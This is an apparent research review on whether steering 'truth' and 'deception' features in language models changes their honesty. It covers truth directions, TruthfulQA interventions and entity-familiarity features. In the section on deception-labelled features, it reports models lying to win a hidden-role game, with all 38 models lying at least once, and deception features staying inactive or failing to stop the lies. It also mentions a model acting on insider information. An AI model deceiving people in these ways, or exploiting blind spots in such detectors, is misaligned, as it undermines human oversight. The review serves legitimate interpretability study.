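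Steering at the end of the statement also rules out the simplest lexical explanation, that the added direction directly raises the score of the word "TRUE". The model predicts that word several tokens later, from a different vector, so the effect can only reach it through attention. The direction also can't come from words like "fact" or "confirmed", because the training statements are bare claims without such words.

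The results for likely and unlikely text are harder to reconcile with the view that these features track truth. Probes trained on that nonfactual dataset classify truth poorly, yet its difference-of-means direction still moved false statements most of the way to "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are so closely correlated in simple statements about Spanish vocabulary, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer. The truth direction was clearly better at moving true statements toward "FALSE", with an effect of 0.95 in the larger model, compared with 0.27 for the direction from likely and unlikely text.

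Negated statements would make a better test. The true ones are mostly the improbable ones, so pushing the model towards truth should no longer have the same effect as pushing it towards plausibility. For this direction, the experiment favours the truth reading over the lexical and assertion readings, but plausibility could still explain part of the effect.

### Steering the answers

Chatbots answer questions more often than they label statements. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered models while they wrote answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch popular misconceptions.

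An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and Li and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. The researchers kept a few dozen of the best heads, and at every token the model wrote, they changed each one's output:

`head output ← head output + α σ θ`

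Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and α is the intervention strength. They compared several ways of choosing θ, each at its best α.

| Direction | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Multiple-choice accuracy | Shift in predictions on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
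| Probe weights | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The random direction had almost no effect, but it is a weak control here because it shifted the model's predictions less than a tenth as much as the difference of means did.

The paper's best-known result is that steering raised the "truthfulness" of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. These figures count answers that are both truthful and informative; the figures for truthfulness alone are 32.7% and 66.6%. Multiple-choice accuracy, which measures how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones, rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. If steering had mainly improved the model's ability to tell true from false, the two measures should have risen by more similar amounts.

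Part of the gain may come from more cautious answers. "I have no comment" counts as truthful on TruthfulQA, and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more such answers. For Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%. The combined score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so the share of informative answers must have fallen from about 93% to 84%. In Alpaca that share stayed near 98%, so evasion can't explain why its score doubled. A habit of doubting popular beliefs could explain it, since the questions are built around such beliefs.

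The directions carried over to other questions without new tuning. The unsteered LLaMA-7B preferred the right answer to a plausible wrong one on 46.6% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and steering raised this to 51.3%. On MMLU, the score rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. These modest gains are hard to attribute to evasion, because the model only ranked answers that others had written. The experiment gives some support to the truth reading, but steering also changed the model's answering style, which none of the three readings describes. When both methods used the same 5% of the questions, prompting the model with example answers outperformed steering, with a combined score of 49.5% against 43.5%.

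Ying and colleagues separated general truth directions from narrow ones before steering with them. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. The measure was how far steering changed this difference:

`log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)`

Directions specific to one domain made the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one, on average. The general direction made the correct answer about 7% less probable relative to the wrong one. It raised the probability of both answers, but raised that of the wrong answer more. The domain-specific directions that worked mostly did so by making the wrong answer less probable.

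These results don't establish that models have a general truth direction but don't use it. The general direction came from training data that included sycophantic answers, which may explain some of its failure, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The tasks also differed. Marks and Tegmark asked models to judge whether a statement was true, whereas Ying and colleagues measured the recall of an answer, and a model could easily use a truth signal for the first task and not the second.

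The effects are also small enough to need a control. Ying and colleagues don't describe steering with random directions, which might also cause a change of 5%. The wrong answers came from other questions, so many were probably implausible as well as false, and a direction for plausibility could have helped the model about as much as one for truth. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest because steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

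In their data, steering did almost nothing on questions where the model started out preferring the wrong answer. Where it was most confident of the right answer, narrow directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. This pattern fits any account of what the features track. *HACK* (2025) reports something similar for false answers. It separates errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge from errors due to missing knowledge, and steering reduced only the first kind. Adding a direction can't supply a fact that the model never learned. If amplifying a "fact" feature fails to improve accuracy, researchers should check whether the model has the knowledge to answer the questions.

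A random feature that is active on the same question is a tougher control than a random direction. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses this control to audit autoencoder features selected because they predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It steers each feature by one, two and four standard deviations and measures how far the margin between the answer options moves. If a feature has a real influence, this movement might be expected to grow with each step. It grew in 51.8% of 8,256 pairings of a selected feature with a question, but also in 46.6% of the pairings with random active features. A rising curve for a single "fact" feature on a few questions would therefore be very weak evidence that the feature influences the model's answers.

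### Features labelled "deception"

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered features of Llama 3.3 70B whose automatic labels mention deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". These features are more like features for "fact" than truth directions are, because researchers chose them by their labels.

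Berg and colleagues mainly wanted to know when models claim to be conscious. They told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed two to four randomly chosen features, and in 16% when they amplified them. They argue that the features may therefore govern honesty, and that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. But nobody knows whether the model is conscious, so the result can't show whether suppression made it more honest.

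On TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions have known answers, the model's average truthfulness was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 categories that could be compared.

The main text gives no score for the unsteered model, so the gap is hard to interpret. If the unsteered model scored 0.44, suppression had no effect and amplification caused the whole gap. If it scored 0.32, suppression raised the score as much as amplification lowered it. If it scored 0.55, both interventions lowered the score. Only the second case would be evidence that suppressing the features makes the model more truthful.

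The main text also has no comparison with random features, and amplifying several of those might lower TruthfulQA scores too. Berg and colleagues did check whether the same steering changed how the model handled violent, sexual and other disfavoured requests. It made little difference, which counts against the idea that the steering was loosening the model's safety training in general, but this check doesn't help distinguish honesty from role-play.

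The second study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), models played a party game in which the hidden leader of one team wins by lying. The researchers wrote a transcript of the first rounds, and each model took over when the other players demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

In public autoencoders for Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive on most of the model's lies. Of the features examined, only one for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

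DeLeeuw and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B using features from Goodfire, the company whose features Berg and colleagues had used. They tried over 100 features related to deception, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods", which appears to be the same one that Berg and colleagues list. Even with the features at the lowest setting, the model continued to claim to be a "Snail" when its assigned role was "Slugmaster". As a positive control, they turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

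The labels might have meant at least three things, and the two studies together give some basis for choosing between them.

| What the features might represent | Lower TruthfulQA scores when amplified | Inactive during lies | Lies continue under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own dishonesty | expected | not expected | not expected |
| Playing a character who deceives | expected | not expected | possible |
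| Deception as a topic | possible | expected | expected |

The topic explanation fits the game best. "I am a Snail" is a lie, but it doesn't mention lying, so a feature for text about deception shouldn't be active on it. Suppressing such a feature should stop the model from discussing deception, much as suppressing the banana feature stopped it from mentioning bananas, but the model could still deceive people.

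Role-play fits Berg and colleagues' results better. Steering the model strongly towards text about cover stories and misdirection may make it write as a deceiver would, including giving wrong answers to TruthfulQA. Both explanations could be right if the features detect deception as a topic and, when amplified enough, also produce a deceptive style. This is plausible given Arad and colleagues' finding that few features both detect and produce the same thing.

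An explanation based on honesty is still possible. Berg and colleagues changed several features at once, while DeLeeuw and colleagues seem to have changed them mostly one at a time. The game also gives the model a strong incentive to lie, which a weak effect on honesty might not overcome. The features that did not activate during lies were in Gemma, whereas the steering was done in Llama. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and some models played the game only twice. Running both tasks with the same features at the same strengths, and comparing the results with the unsteered model's, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

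DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in a second setting, in which a model could act on insider information. They compared average activations for 149 prompts according to whether Llama traded or refused, and the two groups separated visibly. They take this as a sign that the features capture ethical decision-making, but the features that best distinguished the groups included ones for securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A difference in how much of the text is about trading would produce the same separation.

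A "fact" feature could mislead in the same way as these features. It might activate on discussions of facts, stay at zero on most plain true statements, and still make the model write like an encyclopedia when amplified. An experiment like Berg and colleagues' would then make it look like a truth feature, while one like DeLeeuw and colleagues' would make it look useless.

### Recognising a name

The best-controlled intervention on single features concerns a different property, which is whether the model knows anything about a person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored every autoencoder feature on the last token of the name:

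`score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it`

A feature for basketball could score high on players alone, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name and picked the top one. They did the same with the sign reversed to find a feature for unknown names, and excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens.

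In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting pair of features responds to fairly small differences in names. The feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features of this kind were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of 26. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the feature for unknown names was more active and the one for known names less so.

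Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names. It normally answered some and declined others, citing a lack of information.

| Intervention on Gemma 2 2B | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Amplify the feature for unknown names | almost 100% refusal for all four types |
| Amplify the feature for known names | slightly fewer refusals |
| Stop the model from writing to the unknown-name direction | far fewer refusals |

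For the last of these, they edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no layer could add anything along the direction, which tests whether the model needs it. For comparison, they also amplified ten random features at the same layer and strength. Without that comparison, the first result would be hard to trust, because the push was about twice the length of the residual-stream vector.

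They also traced part of the mechanism to certain attention heads, which copy the relevant attribute from a person's name to the end of the prompt when the model recalls a fact about that person. The unknown-name direction reduces these heads' attention to the name. The model then has less information to answer with, which fits the rise in refusals.

Amplifying the known-name feature could make the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist, when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The much simpler explanation is that the feature represents familiarity with a name. If it represented truth, then strengthening the model's sense of truth would have made it state more falsehoods.

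Recognising a name is different from recognising a true sentence. "Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn" is true, and changing the city to Boston makes it false, but the name is equally familiar either way, and the feature is read on "Jordan", before the city appears. A true sentence about an obscure village may contain no name that the model recognises.

Familiarity and truth are still easy to confuse. When a model writes freely, its claims about familiar names are presumably right more often than its claims about unfamiliar ones. A familiarity feature would then predict which claims are accurate, and steering it would change how many false answers the model gives. To separate the two, true and false statements should use the same names, as they do in datasets made by swapping attributes between rows of a table. A familiarity feature should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on those datasets. It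 could still help with the problem that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise, by marking claims the model has no basis for judging.

A model can also recognise a name, know the answer and still give a false one. For questions about entities, *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) separates whether the model has the knowledge from whether its behaviour expresses it. Familiarity with a name relates mainly to whether the model has the knowledge. If a deceptive instruction leaves that knowledge intact, a known-name feature would probably stay active even as the answer becomes false.

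### When steering only adds errors

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the work on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which was trained for step-by-step reasoning, and the detection result replicated. The best single feature, in layer 31, separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). A difference-of-means probe scored 0.859, and a logistic-regression probe one layer later scored 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941). Vicentino calls the feature and the probe statistically indistinguishable, but the intervals are wide enough that the probe could still be better.

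However, steering Vicentino's model with the single best feature had no effect on whether it answered or declined. If the feature controlled this behavior, adjusting it should have made the model decline when it didn't know and answer when it did. The original effect was already weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B, so size may matter, but Vicentino's model also differs in its training and type of autoencoder.

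Removing 200 features together had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than removing 200 random features, which would count as a success by the usual standard for controls. Vicentino then used the language model Claude to judge whether the answers about known names were correct.

| Answers about known names | Before | After removing 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
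| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 30% | 23% |

The intervention made the model answer slightly more often but eliminated every correct answer. Wrong answers rose by 15 points, with about half the increase from answers that had been correct and half from cases where the model had given no clear answer. Vicentino concludes that the features induce hallucination rather than control calibration, and that beating random features is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a proposed mechanism.

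The low starting point weakens the example a little, because a model that gets only 8% of questions about "known" names right may not know much of what the questions ask for. Even so, the lesson applies to a "fact" feature. If removing that feature changes far more true/false judgments than removing random features does, the model could have lost the ability to tell true claims from false ones, or some of the knowledge it uses to judge them. Checking the answers themselves, as Vicentino did, would at least show whether the model still knows the relevant facts.

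### Directions tied to words that carry content

So far, a feature's close tie to a word has counted as a reason to doubt that the feature tracks truth. The Jacobian lens, the method Sutradhar and Roger used to look for signs of falsity, gives a reason to be more careful about that inference.

The lens comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic. It assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction according to the average effect of that direction on the model's later output. In outline, if J is a matrix that records how small changes in the residual-stream vector h affect the final vector, averaged over many texts, then

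`score(t) ≈ w_t · (J h) = v_t · h, where v_t = Jᵀ w_t`

As before, w_t is the output matrix's row for the token t, and v_t is the token's direction in the middle of the model. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the calculation reduces to the simpler one behind promoted tokens, which ignores the later layers. J is still an average, so it can miss effects that a direction has only in particular contexts.

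A direction of this kind is tied to a word by definition. According to Gurnee and colleagues, these directions make the model more likely to write the words they are tied to, but they also carry the intermediate steps of its unspoken reasoning, and many different later computations can use them as inputs.

In one example, swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer about a number of legs from 8 to 6. The direct effect of the "ant" direction on the output would be to favour "ant", not "6", so something in the later layers must have used the new animal to work out or look up its number of legs.

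A single changed number suggests that the direction represents the animal but can't establish it. "Ant" and "six" are associated in text, just as "Paris" and "France" are, so the result could be word association with one extra step. A stronger test would apply the same swap before several different questions, about legs, diet or how the animal catches its food. If each answer changed to the one that is right for ants, the direction would represent the animal, and it would make little sense to call that mere association.

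Most of the outside commentary concerns a larger claim, the comparison with a theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many processes can use. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, discuss whether the comparison holds in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their questions led to some changes in the Anthropic report while it was still in progress. *J-Space*, an explanatory article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. We can ask what a word's direction does in later layers without settling these questions.

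The spider example shows that a feature promoting forms of "fact" isn't necessarily lexical, because later layers might use its direction for more than producing the word. But the example doesn't make it much more likely that the feature tracks truth. A direction for "spider" carries the idea of a spider, so a direction for "fact" presumably carries the idea of a fact. That idea can be active while a model processes a false claim, just as people have it in mind when they ask whether something is a fact.

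Directions for "true" and "false" are better candidates, because the model might activate them when it judges whether a claim is true. Sutradhar and Roger's falsity signal, which rose when the prompt contained a false claim, is some evidence for this. But that result comes only from reading the model's activations, whereas the evidence in the spider example comes from the swap.

The matching experiment would swap the direction for "false" with the one for "true" after a claim such as "Paris is in Japan", then ask which currency a visitor to Paris needs. If the answer changed from euros to yen, the direction would be functioning as a belief, because a direction that only promoted words like "true" would not be expected to promote "yen". If the model wrote "true" more often but still answered "euros", the direction would have changed the model's wording but not what it represents about Paris.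 The researcher would also need to make the same swap after a claim about another city, to check that it doesn't produce "yen" there too.
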